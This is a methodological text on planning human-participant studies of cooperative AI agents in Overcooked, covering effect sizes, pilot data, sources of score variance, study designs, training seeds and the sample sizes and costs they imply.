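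Statisticians disagree about how to teach this problem. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that exaggeration calculations don't help researchers design studies or interpret results. He would rather teach the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant. In a reply on the same page, Gelman defends the calculations and recommends analysing a design before collecting data. The critical effect size is simpler to use because it doesn't require assuming a true effect. With 15 people per group, it is 0.75. Anyone who doubts that two good agents differ by that much already has reason to distrust a significant result from such a study. But estimating how large the overestimate is likely to be still requires assuming a true effect.

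Lakens would use an estimate from a single earlier study only if that study closely resembled the new one, had a low risk of publication bias and was large enough to be precise. A cautious planner can also replace the estimate with the lower end of its 60% confidence interval, a method called safeguard power. This lowers the Fictitious Co-Play lead from 0.52 to 0.46 and the exaggerated estimate above from 0.63 to 0.42, though 0.42 is still well above the true 0.3. A formal correction for publication bias can change the plan much more. In one example in the chapter, it raises the required sample from 17 to 73 people per condition.

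### Whether recent methods are closer together

The difference a study should detect depends heavily on which agent it uses for comparison. Fictitious Co-Play outscored self-play by 0.81 and behaviour cloning by 0.52. A study sized to detect the difference from self-play would have only about 40% of the participants needed for the comparison with behaviour cloning.

Recent studies include stronger baselines. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) introduces a method for steering a whole team's behaviour and compares it with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and GAMMA. GAMMA, developed by Liang and colleagues, trains agents with partners produced by a generative model. The most important difference in such a comparison is the new method's improvement over the best baseline, which can't be larger than its improvement over self-play.

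The human results suggest that some of these gaps are small, but they don't show a steady decline. Liang and colleagues' technique gained about 5 points on one layout and 24 on the other, so the same change in training can produce a gap that is easy or hard to detect, depending on the layout. No two studies used the same rivals, layouts and episode lengths, so even a real trend over the years would be hard to establish. It seems reasonable to plan for a difference of less than 0.5 when comparing two strong methods, and to treat the gap over self-play as an upper limit.

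Researchers can increase the gap by choosing kitchens in which the partner matters. *Beyond Partner Diversity* uses Forced Coordination, Asymmetric Advantages and Pipeline, with teams of two and three, because high scores there require the players to work together. This is a fair way to gain power if the conclusion covers only such kitchens. The gap may still differ between these kitchens. In the tests by Gessler and colleagues, swapping partners mattered a great deal in Forced Coordination but not at all in the two-player version of Asymmetric Advantages.

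### Why simulated gaps are a poor target

A human proxy can supply a precise estimate of a gap before anyone pays a participant. Unfortunately, it is a precise estimate of a different quantity. Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play and its reduced version with several kinds of simulated partner, in episodes of 540 steps:

| Simulated partner | Fictitious Co-Play, soups | Reduced version, soups | Gap |
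|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| Agents that act at random | 8.6 | 1.0 | 7.6 |

The gap depends heavily on the partner. Scaled down to the 300 steps of the human study, the gap with the proxy is about 3.3 soups, nearly as large as the 3.4 soups that people and agents averaged in total. With people, the effect was 0.95, or about 1.9 soups if s was two soups. The same agent did better with the proxy and with people, but a study planned around the proxy gap would have had too few participants.

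Standardized effects from simulation are even less suitable for a human study's power calculation. The averages with the human proxy had standard deviations of about 0.45 soups across five training seeds, so the gap of 5.9 soups is 13 standard deviations. Those standard deviations measure how much an agent's average over many games changes when researchers retrain it, not how much scores differ from person to person.

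People may also narrow the gap by adapting to the weaker agent, as Carroll and colleagues suspected. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents kept to one route to the serving area even when the player was standing in it, and people could learn to keep out of the way. The test statistic from their human study implies that the agent trained with a human model led the others by roughly half a standard deviation, assuming equal groups and a tie between the other two.

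Gaps can also grow when people replace simulated partners, as they did for Liang and colleagues' best agent, so halving every simulated gap would not solve the problem. Better simulated partners may help. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tests agents with 12 partners that have different preferences about how to play, on the grounds that this makes them vary more like people. It still includes a separate study with people.

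Another difficulty is that people usually score lower than simulated partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* attributes this to differences in participants' experience with Overcooked. Varied experience also widens the spread of scores, which shrinks a standardized effect even if the difference in soups stays the same. That study reports scores as fractions of what self-play agents achieve on the same layout, so a planner has to convert them to soups before using them.

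### What a pilot can and cannot estimate

A pilot with the researchers' own agents, layouts and participants avoids most of these problems of translation, but its small size makes its estimate imprecise. With 10 people per method, the standard error of a standardized effect is √(2/10), or about 0.45. If the true effect is 0.5, 95% of such pilots will give an estimate between about −0.4 and 1.4. Chance could easily produce an estimate of 1.0, which would lead to a main study with 16 people per method, or 0.2, which would lead to one with 393.

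Sim illustrates the problem with 20 simulated pilots of 34 people, all with a true effect of half a standard deviation. If researchers ran the main study only when the pilot's confidence interval lay entirely above the smallest difference of interest, 11 of the 20 pilots would lead to a main study. In another set of simulations, researchers ran the main study whenever the pilot's estimate exceeded 0.25. They went ahead after 19% of pilots when the true effect was zero, and stopped after 19% when the true effect was 0.5.

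Pilots also tend to overestimate the effect. One cause is what Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call follow-up bias, which arises because researchers tend to continue only when the pilot looks promising. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 and a group continues only if its pilot, with 10 people per method, shows at least 0.5. About a third of pilots will pass, and their average estimate will be 0.79. Albers and Lakens also warn against basing the sample size calculation on η², a common measure of the share of variation that the methods explain. It tends to be too high in small samples because group averages always differ a little by chance.

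A pilot is much better at estimating the standard deviation, which researchers need to turn a target difference in soups into a standardized effect. They can subtract each method's average from its scores and then pool the scores from all methods, so every participant contributes to the estimate. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation study of medical pilots, recommends at least 70 people for a precise estimate. That is as many as took part in some published cooking studies, so a research group may do better to take the standard deviation from an earlier study with the same layouts and episode length. A smaller pilot can still show whether players understand the instructions and how many leave before the end.

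Even a good estimate of the standard deviation leaves the target effect size somewhat uncertain. Suppose the smallest difference of interest is half a soup and the pilot gives a standard deviation of two soups, so the standardized effect is 0.25. If the estimate comes from 20 people, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.9 soups, and the effect anywhere from 0.17 to 0.33. With 70 people, the plausible range for the effect narrows to 0.21 to 0.29. Cook and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation across such a range before fixing the sample size.

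## Where the variation in scores comes from, and what short episodes do to it

The standard deviation in a power calculation combines several kinds of variation. Some people are better players, some kitchens are easier, and some games go badly by chance. A study's design determines how much each kind affects the comparison between two methods, so two studies with the same agents and kitchens can need very different numbers of people.

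### The parts of a single score

Besides the training method, at least six things affect the score from one episode:

| Source of variation | Example | If each person plays every method | With more episodes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player skill | One person plans the next soup while another hunts for the right key | Cancels | Stays the same |
| Layout | Soups take longer in a crowded kitchen | Cancels if the person plays every method on the same layout | Stays the same |
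| Practice | The sixth game goes better than the first | Cancels on average if the order is random or balanced | Changes, because people keep learning |
| Training seed | One agent circles clockwise, another from the same method anticlockwise | Remains | Shrinks only if the episodes use agents from different seeds |
| Participant-by-method variation | An agent that can do most of the work alone helps a novice more than an expert | Remains | Stays the same |
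| Episode noise | The cooks collide at the wrong moment and lose a soup | Remains | Shrinks |

Participant-by-method variation arises when the gap between two agents' scores is larger for some people than for others. Zhang and colleagues found behaviour that could produce it. In Coordination Ring, their agent tended to put its onion in the nearest available pot when its partner was well trained, but to carry it to the other pot when its partner was less trained, so that at least one soup would start cooking. An agent like this might add a soup to a novice's score and nothing to an expert's. The partners in that test were simulated, but the agent's estimates of real participants' skill loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported.

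People's opinions of an agent differ too. In the *CooT* study, one participant called the behaviour-cloned agent "the smartest one" and another called it "such an idiot". Both had played eight games with it, so one unlucky game probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

An easy kitchen raises both methods' scores, so that effect cancels when the methods are compared. The gap between them can still depend on the kitchen, as it did for Liang and colleagues' technique. Differences between training seeds don't cancel, because each method has its own agents, and extra participants can't make up for having few seeds. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) drew each agent at random from five seeds.

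### From the parts to the precision of a comparison

Suppose N people each play k episodes with method A and k with method B, on one layout and in a balanced order. A person's average score with A contains that person's skill, their particular fit with A, and the average noise of k episodes. Their average with B contains the same skill, their fit with B, and the noise of k other episodes. Subtracting one average from the other removes the skill. What remains is two lots of participant-by-method variation and two lots of episode noise, and averaging over N people divides the total by N:

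variance of the difference = 2 × (participant-by-method variance + episode variance / k) / N

In a between-participant design, N people play with A and another N with B. Skill no longer cancels, because the two averages come from different people:

variance of the difference = 2 × (skill variance + participant-by-method variance + episode variance / k) / N

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Both formulas leave out variation between training seeds, so they apply only to the particular agents in the study. "Participant-by-method variance" here means the variance across people in how well a person fits with one method, so the variance of the true gap between two methods is twice as large.

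To see what the formulas imply, take the standard deviation of 40 points from the earlier examples, which is a variance of 1,600. Suppose that skill accounts for 800 of this, participant-by-method variation for 200 and episode noise for 600. These figures are only illustrative. With 40 people in total, the standard error of the difference would be:

| Episodes per method | Each person plays both methods | 20 people play each method |
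|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 points | 12.6 points |
| 2 | 5.0 points | 11.4 points |
| 4 | 4.2 points | 10.7 points |
| 8 | 3.7 points | 10.4 points |
| No limit | 3.2 points | 10.0 points |

Having each person play with both agents halves the standard error when there is one episode per agent, so the between-participant study would need four times as many people to match it. Extra episodes help the within-participant study at first, but even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 3.2 points, because people differ in how well they play with each agent and the study samples only 40 of them. In the between-participant study, extra episodes barely reduce the standard error, since most of it comes from differences in skill.

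The benefit of a within-participant design depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from differences in skill. If everyone were equally good at Overcooked, the design's only advantage would be that each person supplies data for both methods. Skill is rarely that uniform in online samples. In *NestRL* (2026), for example, 6 of the 25 participants had never played Overcooked.

### Why one-minute episodes are noisy

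A one-minute score depends on only a few soups. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people and agents delivered about 3.4 soups per episode, so a collision that prevents one delivery lowers the score by nearly a third. If deliveries occurred completely at random at this rate, the count would have a standard deviation of √3.4, or 1.8 soups (37 points).

Real cooking is more regular than that, because each soup needs three onions and time to cook. The results from Sarkar and colleagues give a rough upper limit on the noise. In Coordination Ring, 25 participants delivered at least 1.2 more dishes with the best agent than with any other, with p-values below 0.001. If the test used each person's average over two games, the standard deviation of participants' differences between agents was at most 1.6 dishes. The within-participant formula then implies that the noise in a single 40-second game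 was at most 1.6 dishes, or 32 points, even if participant-by-method variation was zero.

The time limit adds to the noise, because an unfinished soup scores nothing. In a one-minute game, a pair that takes 15 seconds per soup finishes its fourth just in time and scores 80. A pair that takes 16 seconds, only one second more, scores 60, and so does a pair that takes 19. In the 200-step games that Zhang and colleagues' participants played, cooking takes 20 steps, so a pot that isn't full by step 180 can't produce a soup in time.

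This rounding matters less when scores are high. If the episode is equally likely to end at any point in the making of a soup, the pair loses 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. The loss lowers every method's average by a similar amount, so it mostly cancels when methods are compared. But when pairs deliver only one or two soups, a method that usually gets them close to a first soup may score no better than one that leaves them stuck.

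The start of an episode also matters more in a short game. People need time to see which way the agent moves and which jobs it will do. If this takes 15 seconds, it uses a quarter of a one-minute game but only a sixteenth of a four-minute game.

### What longer episodes measure

A longer episode contains more soups, so chance events matter less relative to the total. It also gives more weight to how well the pair works after the first confusion, which can change the ranking of the methods. Suppose people need 10 seconds to get used to agent A and then make a soup every 15 seconds. With agent B, they need 25 seconds but then make a soup every 12 seconds:

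| Length of game | Soups with A | Soups with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 | 2 |
| 4 minutes | 15 | 17 |

Both results are correct. The agent that is easier to understand at first scores higher in the short game, but the one that is more productive once people know it scores higher in the long game, so a study should use the game length that matches its question.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, which suited an agent meant to adapt within a game, including when its partner changes style. The agent compares the partner's moves with several learned styles of play and responds to the style that fits best. In a simulated test that replaced the partner halfway through a game of 2,400 steps, a version of the agent that was slow to revise its estimate of the partner's style earned less in the second half. A one-minute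 game would leave little time for such a difference to show.

In the human study, each person played three four-minute games, one with each agent, and the session took about half an hour. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other two. This result covers both the first encounter and the adaptation that followed, so it doesn't show which agent people would do best with in their first minute.

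Researchers can also split four minutes of play into four one-minute games. This loses more time to starting up and to unfinished soups than one long game does, but it provides repeated scores from which researchers can estimate episode noise. Each game can also use an agent trained by the same method from a different seed. This is useful for studies of zero-shot coordination because every game is then the person's first with that particular agent. If the person played the same agent four times, only the first game would be a first encounter.

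### When people and agents both adapt

Repeated games with one agent are the right choice for studying adaptation, but they make the average score harder to interpret. The *CooT* agent draws on a record of up to five previous games with its partner. Each participant played eight games, and the record started empty, so the agent had a full record only in the last three. The reported average covers all eight. In tests with simulated partners, the agent improved over its first 15 games, so eight may have been too few for it to reach its best level with people.

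Participants adapted at the same time, and they couldn't always tell who was learning. The behaviour-cloned agent in that study used only the current state of the kitchen, so it could not learn from one game to the next, but one participant wrote that it "learns very fast". The researchers counted comments about adaptation from 3 of the 36 participants for this agent and from 9 for the new one. The 3 are a baseline for how often people credit an agent with a change that must have come from themselves or from chance.

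In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022), people played 40-second games in Counter Circuit with five agents in a random order, then with all five again. The researchers reported each agent's score in the first game as its score before adaptation and its score in the second as its score after. Comparing the agents' second scores is fair, because on average those games came equally late in the session. The rise from the first game to the second is harder to interpret, because it combines the agent's adaptation, the person's growing knowledge of that agent and general practice. Including an agent that can't adapt would help, because any rise in its scores must come from the person.

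### What happens over 20 episodes

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, followed people for longer. They built software for making grid games and turning them into online experiments, and tried it out on Cramped Room with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant played 20 episodes, either with one self-play agent or with the same human partner throughout. Excluding inactive participants left 23 people who played with the agent and 18 human pairs.

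The human pairs improved steadily, while scores with the agent stayed roughly flat, with no statistically significant change over the 20 episodes. People still changed how they played with the agent, delivering a growing share of the soups themselves. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, so the person's improvement hardly affected the total.

The explanation fits the finding by Gessler and colleagues that swapping an agent's partner barely changed the score in Cramped Room. Practice may still matter in other kitchens, since participants' scores rose with practice in the study by Liang and colleagues, which used harder layouts. The flat result comes from only 23 people and one agent, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, so the people in them may have differed from the start.

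Suppose one agent is so strong and independent that people's learning barely affects the score, while another agent relies on people improving. The gap between the two agents' scores will then change over the session. Early games would favour the independent agent, and later games might favour the other. Reporting only an average over all games would hide this change, so the gap is also worth plotting by episode.

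### The human study by Liang and colleagues

Liang and colleagues' study included most of these kinds of variation. They recruited 80 people to play 60-second games with nine agents on two layouts. Some of the agents trained against ordinary populations of partners, others against partners produced by a generative model, and one against a behaviour-cloned human. The layouts were Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make two dishes from different ingredients and so have more ways to divide the work.

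Many participants were novices, so skill and practice were probably large sources of variation. The within-participant design removes the effect of skill from the comparisons. But playing one layout once with each of nine agents takes nine minutes, long enough for a novice to improve noticeably.

The study's reported precision is harder to explain. One agent's average score was 26.24, with a standard error of 0.96. If every delivery earns 20 points, no single game can score 26.24. The least variable set of scores with this average contains only 20s and 40s, with about 31% of games at 40. Its standard deviation is

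20 × √(0.312 × 0.688) = 9.3 points

A standard error of 0.96 then requires (9.3 / 0.96)², or at least 93 games. This is a low estimate because it assumes that no pair delivered zero or three soups. If the standard deviation was 20 points, the average would need to include about 434 games.

The study had 80 participants. If each played once with every agent on both layouts, there were 80 games per agent on each layout. If each played on only one layout, there were about 40. Both numbers are below the 434 games needed for each agent on each layout, which would have taken about 98 minutes of play per person.

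This doesn't yet prove that the standard error is wrong, because the calculation assumes that scores come in steps of 20, and some versions of Overcooked award points differently. In the multi-recipe kitchen in *CooT*'s simulated tests, a soup can earn 20 points, 10 points or a penalty of 10. If the 26.24 came from a game with steps of 10, the smallest possible standard deviation would be 4.8 points, and 26 games could be enough. The average would then be possible with 40 games, but only if the scores varied surprisingly little.

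The researchers may also have subtracted each person's own average before calculating the standard error. This is a reasonable way to compare agents in a within-participant study, and it makes the error smaller. The adjusted scores would no longer come in steps of 20, so the minimum of 93 games wouldn't apply. To settle the matter, a reader would need to know how the game awarded points, how many games went into each average and how the researchers calculated the error.

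If none of these explanations holds, the printed errors are too small. The 4.91-point gain on Counter Circuit was already too uncertain to count as a finding, and it would be even more uncertain. The 24-point gain on the other layout would probably still count as a finding, because with 40 games per agent and a standard deviation of 20 points, it would be more than five standard errors from zero.

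*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* later studied the same two layouts with 40 participants. Each participant played six rounds, each with a different agent, so each agent played at most about 40 games. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of an agent's average score would be at least about 3.2 points.

### Choosing who plays with which agent

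The within-participant design is usually the better choice for short cooking games, because people differ so much in skill and can play with several agents in one session. Its advantage grows with the number of methods, because a between-participant study needs a separate group for each one. In the illustrative example, where skill accounts for half the variance of a score, a between-participant study needs four times as many people for the same precision when comparing two methods, and twelve times as many when comparing six.

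The analysis has to use the pairing to remove differences in participants' skill from the error. Zhang and colleagues had everyone play with all six agents but compared the scores using Welch's t-test, which treats them as coming from separate groups, so those differences stayed in the error.

The main drawback is carry-over, which happens when playing with one agent changes how a person plays with the next. Someone who has spent a game circling clockwise with agent A may collide repeatedly with agent B if B goes the other way. They may also learn from A to pass onions over the counter and then do the same with B. Unlike general practice, which improves play with any later agent, carry-over depends on which agent came before. It can also affect ratings, since an average partner may seem good after a bad one.

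A between-participant design avoids carry-over between agents, and it may be the only practical choice when each person needs a long time with one agent. In the study by McDonald and Gonzalez, 20 episodes took about 15 minutes. If each person repeated them with six agents, the session would take about an hour and a half, and people would be tired well before the end.

Researchers can also combine the designs. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, each person played with all three agents but on only one of three layouts. Differences in skill between players therefore canceled out in comparisons between agents, and each person played three four-minute games instead of nine. The estimates of differences between layouts were less precise, but the researchers had little interest in which layout was easier.

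A within-participant study also contains a small between-participant study, because nothing can carry over into a person's first game. Researchers can compare the agents on first games alone and see whether the ranking changes. This check is weak when there are many agents. With 73 people and six agents, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, each agent would have about 12 first games, or six on each layout.

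### Practice, fatigue and the order of play

Practice before the scored games reduces how much people improve during them. In *NestRL*, people played one practice episode and ten more with simple rule-based agents before playing with the agents being tested. Sarkar and colleagues gave people two solo games in each kitchen. Solo practice teaches the controls and the recipe, but not how to share the space, so people are still likely to improve once they have a partner.

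Fatigue has the opposite effect, lowering scores as a session goes on. Lou and colleagues asked each person to play eight one-minute games on each of five layouts. That is 40 minutes of play in a session meant to last about 40 minutes, so participants had little time to rest. In a session like this, people may improve in the first half and tire in the second. The order in which they play with the agents would then still affect their scores, even if their average is the same for the first ten games and the last ten.

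Random order stops practice and fatigue from consistently favouring one agent, but they still add noise. Suppose scores rise by 4 points from each game to the next, and people play nine agents in a random order. One person may play A first and B last, while another does the reverse. These differences in order add 240 to the variance of the difference between a person's scores with two agents. That variance was 1,600 in the illustrative example, so the study would need 15% more people for the same precision.

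A Latin square controls the order more tightly. It is a set of orders in which each agent appears equally often in each position. The balanced version below also has each agent follow every other agent equally often:

| Group | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

If the four groups are the same size, a steady effect of practice adds the same amount to every agent's average. An even number of agents needs as many orders as there are agents, and an odd number needs twice as many. Nine agents would need 18 orders, so a balanced study could have 72 or 90 people, but not 80. Exclusions usually upset the balance slightly, but the analysis can correct for this by including each game's position in the order.

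Even a balanced Latin square doesn't remove carry-over completely, because no agent ever follows itself. Suppose playing with A teaches people something that adds 8 points to their next game. In the table, B follows A in one of the four orders, so B's average rises by 2 points. The same is true of C and D, but A's average doesn't change, so A looks 2 points worse than it should compared with the others. A short practice game before people switch agents may weaken the effect, but it makes the session longer.

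A study can present its layouts in a fixed order if it doesn't compare them. Li and colleagues gave everyone the five kitchens in the same order, so people were more experienced by the time they reached the last one. But they randomised the order of the two agents within each kitchen and didn't compare scores across kitchens.

### Estimating the parts from data

Anyone with scores from at least two methods, and at least two games per person with each, can estimate the parts of the variance. The calculation has three steps:

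1. Measure how much a person's scores vary between games with the same method, after removing the average effect of practice. This gives the episode variance.
2. Calculate each person's average difference between the two methods and find the variance of these differences. Halve it and subtract the episode variance divided by k. The result is the participant-by-method variance.
3. Measure how strongly people's scores with one method go together with their scores with the other. The covariance between the two estimates the skill variance.

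For example, suppose people play two games with each agent, the episode variance is 600, and the variance of the personal differences is 1,000. The participant-by-method variance is then 1,000 / 2 − 600 / 2 = 200. In a small sample this estimate can be negative, which means the true value is too small for the data to detect.

McDonald and Gonzalez have made public their data from 460 games that 23 people played with one agent. Researchers can use the data to estimate episode noise and how much scores change over 20 games. But with only one agent, nobody can separate a person's general skill from their fit with that agent. The recordings that Carroll and colleagues released, which other groups use to train human proxies, come from pairs of people and include no AI partner.

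The *CooT* design is much better suited to this purpose. Its 36 participants each played eight games with each of four agents, and the researchers recorded all 1,152 games. An analysis of those scores could estimate every part of the variance except the parts due to layout and training seed. But 36 people is still a small sample for estimating how much people differ, so the true variance between people could plausibly be anywhere from two thirds of the estimate to 1.7 times the estimate.

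When each participant plays only one game per method, researchers can't separate participant-by-method variation from episode noise. They don't need to if they plan to use the same design, because the standard deviation of participants' score differences between methods already includes both in the right proportions. They need separate estimates only if they want to change the number of episodes.

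## Calculating the number of participants

To turn the variance formulas into a number of people, researchers have to choose a target gap and put a value on each kind of variation. For a study with 80% power at the 5% significance level, in which everyone plays k episodes with each of two methods, the number of people is

N = 15.7 × (participant-by-method variance + episode variance / k) / Δ²

where Δ is the target gap. If separate groups play each method, skill no longer cancels:

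n per method = 15.7 × (skill variance + participant-by-method variance + episode variance / k) / Δ²

### The sample-size table

The table below sets the episode variance to 1, the participant-by-method variance to 0.1 and the skill variance to 0.5. These values are assumptions, and anyone with data from a similar study should replace them.

| Design | Episodes per method | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.15 |
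|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays both methods (people in all) | 1 | 70 | 192 | 768 |
| | 2 | 38 | 105 | 419 |
| | 4 | 22 | 62 | 245 |
| | 8 | 15 | 40 | 157 |
| | No limit | 7 | 18 | 70 |
| Separate groups (people per method) | 1 | 101 | 280 | 1,117 |
| | 4 | 54 | 149 | 594 |
| | 8 | 46 | 127 | 506 |
| | No limit | 38 | 105 | 419 |

Because the episode variance is 1, the gaps are in units of the standard deviation of one episode's noise. If that standard deviation is about 1.2 soups, as in the earlier illustrative example, the three gaps are 0.6, 0.36 and 0.18 soups. Detecting half a soup would then take 100 people with one episode per method, or 32 with four. The effects calculated for Fictitious Co-Play, which led behaviour cloning by 0.52, use a similar unit. The standard deviation of one episode's noise is smaller than that of all scores, so a gap of 0.3 here is smaller than an effect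 of 0.3 in the basic formula.

With four episodes per method and a gap of 0.3, a study with separate groups needs 298 people in total, nearly five times as many as the 62 needed if everyone plays both methods. It also needs more than twice as many games, 1,192 against 496.

These figures are calculated using the normal distribution. A t-test needs about two more people in the first design and about one more per method in the second. The figures also count only people who remain after exclusions and assume a single comparison, so a study will need more participants if it excludes disengaged players or corrects for multiple tests.

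### Changing the assumptions

The participant-by-method variance is the hardest value to guess, because few studies have the repeated games needed to estimate it. It matters little when each person plays one episode per method and a great deal when they play many. For a gap of 0.3, with everyone playing both methods:

| Participant-by-method variance | One episode | Four episodes | Eight episodes |
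|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 | 44 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 192 | 62 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 227 | 96 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 262 | 131 | 110 |

A plan for eight episodes and 40 people therefore depends heavily on the assumption that people agree about which agent is better to play with. If the participant-by-method variance were a third of the episode variance, as in the earlier illustrative example, the same study would need about twice as many people. Without a pilot to estimate this variance, it seems sensible to plan for 0.3.

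Skill variance affects only the design with separate groups. With four episodes and a gap of 0.3, that design needs 62 people per method if everyone is equally skilled, 149 if the skill variance is 0.5, and 236 if it is 1.

Under the table's assumptions, we can also estimate the smallest gap that published designs could detect with 80% power. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 36 people played one episode with each agent on each layout, which gives a smallest detectable gap of about 0.7. *CooT* also had 36 people, but with eight episodes per agent it could detect a gap of about 0.31.

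### When more episodes stop helping

Under the table's assumptions, ten episodes per method reduce the episode noise to 0.1, which equals the participant-by-method variance. Adding more episodes, however many, would then reduce the required number of participants by less than half.

Extra episodes usually stop being worth their cost at about the same point. Suppose each participant costs $5 for instructions, practice and questions, plus 25 cents for each one-minute episode. To detect a gap of 0.3 between two methods, the study would cost:

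| Episodes per method | People | Minutes of play each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 2 | $1,056 |
| 2 | 105 | 4 | $630 |
| 4 | 62 | 8 | $434 |
| 8 | 40 | 16 | $360 |
| 16 | 29 | 32 | $377 |
| 32 | 23 | 64 | $483 |

The cheapest number of episodes per method is

√(episode variance / participant-by-method variance × fixed cost per person / cost of one more episode with every method)

Here the best number of episodes is √(10 × 5 / 0.50), or 10. With six methods, adding an episode with each method costs $1.50, and the best number drops to about six. The cost curve is quite flat near its minimum, so using four or eight episodes instead of ten wastes little money. Using four also means recruiting more people, which protects the study if the participant-by-method variance is higher than expected.

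Psychologists face the same choice between testing more people and giving each person more trials. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019) reanalysed eight datasets in *Power contours* by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of people and trials. In one experiment, 38 people responded more slowly to a target when a cue had pointed them to the wrong side of the screen. That experiment could reach 80% power with more than 20 people doing fewer than 10 trials each, or with 8 people doing more than 50 each. In all eight datasets, results varied more within a person than between people, so extra trials helped.

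In a gambling task, 504 participants chose cards from four decks, two of which paid better. Increasing the number of choices per person from 5 to 40 halved the required sample from 400 people to 200, but a further increase to 100 choices reduced it very little.

The gambling data also show how extra trials can reduce power. People preferred the bad decks for roughly the first 20 choices and learned to prefer the good ones later. When Baker and colleagues kept the choices in order, power was high over the first 40 choices because people were choosing worse than chance. It fell to nearly zero at around 60 choices, then recovered to 80% by about 80 choices because people were choosing better than chance. A cooking study could have the same problem if one agent leads in the early games and the other in the later ones. More games would then make the estimate of the average difference between the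 agents more precise, but would also shrink that difference.

### One trained agent or a training method

The calculations so far apply to particular agents. If a company has trained two agents and wants to know which one its customers will play better with, the table gives the right number of people. A paper that recommends a training method makes a broader claim, because anyone who follows the recommendation will start from a new training seed and get a different agent. The study then has two samples, one of people and one of agents, and either can be too small.

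*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows how to calculate the power of such studies in psychology. In one example, participants judge photographs of faces from two ethnic groups, and the researchers want conclusions that hold for other people and other faces. Every participant judges every face, but each face belongs to only one group. A cooking study has the same structure if every participant plays with every agent, since each agent is trained with only one method.

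With S seeds per method, each used in an equal share of the games, the formula gains one term:

variance of the difference = 2 × (seed variance / S + participant-by-method variance / N + episode variance / (kN))

Recruiting more people reduces the last two terms but not the first. Suppose the seed variance is 0.05 and each method has five seeds. With an unlimited number of people, the variance of the difference is still 0.02 and the standard error 0.14. A gap of 0.3 is then 2.12 standard errors, which gives 56% power if the seed variance is known. A t-test estimates that variance from the ten agents, which lowers the power to about 46%.

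| Seeds per method | Highest possible power, gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.15 | People needed for 80% power at a gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 38% | 13% | Impossible |
| 5 | 94% | 56% | 19% | Impossible |
| 10 | Over 99% | 85% | 32% | 478 |
| 15 | Over 99% | 96% | 45% | 146 |
| 20 | Over 99% | 99% | 56% | 109 |
| 30 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 74% | 87 |

The last column assumes four episodes per method. All the power values use a normal approximation, so the true power is somewhat lower, especially in the top rows.

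A seed variance of 0.05 is a guess, but not an extreme one. In simulation, the average scores of Strouse and colleagues' agents had a standard deviation of about 0.45 soups across seeds, or 0.25 soups when scaled down to the length of the human episodes. If the noise in one episode has a standard deviation of 1.2 soups, the seed variance is about 0.04. Researchers can estimate this variance for their own agents by having each one play many games with a human proxy, although seeds may differ more or less when the agents play with people.

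A study with the 62 participants from the main table would have 80% power to detect a gap of 0.3 between particular agents, but with five seeds per method, only about 40% power to detect the same gap between methods. Doubling the number of participants would raise this to 47%, while doubling the number of seeds would raise it to 54%. Judd and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb: when one sample is much smaller than the other and the two vary by similar amounts, enlarging the smaller one usually helps more. They mention a review of lie-detection research in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets. The imbalance is often greater in cooking studies. The two known to have drawn agents from five seeds per method each had 40 participants.

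The worst case is a study with one agent per method. With a seed variance of 0.05, the gap between two agents from the same method has a standard deviation of 0.32, so it is often as large as the effect the study is designed to detect. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, and 62 people play four episodes with one agent from each. A paired t-test will find a significant difference about 53% of the time. With 245 people, it will find one about 74% of the time. The two agents do differ, and a larger sample is better at detecting that difference, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to the methods.

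A study can include more agents without lengthening each participant's session. Judd and colleagues show that, for the same number of responses per person, giving each participant different targets (here, agents) is always more powerful than giving everyone the same ones. If producing that many targets is impractical, they suggest dividing participants into groups, each with its own set. For example, 110 people could form five groups, and each group could play four agents per method that no other group plays. This gives 20 seeds per method, and each person still plays only four episodes with each method.

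The extra work is in training the agents. With Fictitious Co-Play, a fully independent agent requires its own 32 partners and its own final training run. Reusing one set of partners for every seed takes much less computation, but the sample then contains no variation from the choice of partners, so the study may underestimate how much the method's results vary.

### Simulating the study

The formulas assume that scores follow a bell curve and everyone finishes. Real scores come in steps of 20 and can't fall below zero, and some people leave early. Simulation can handle these complications. Researchers choose a size for the gap, simulate many studies with a gap of that size, analyse each one as they would the real data, and count how often they detect the gap.

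Card and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which 65% of people prefer one of two chatbots. Each simulated study draws a sample of people with that preference and tests whether the split differs from 50–50. The test detects the difference in more than 80% of studies with 100 people, but in only about 30% of studies with 25. A researcher could run the same simulation for a study of which cooking partner people prefer.

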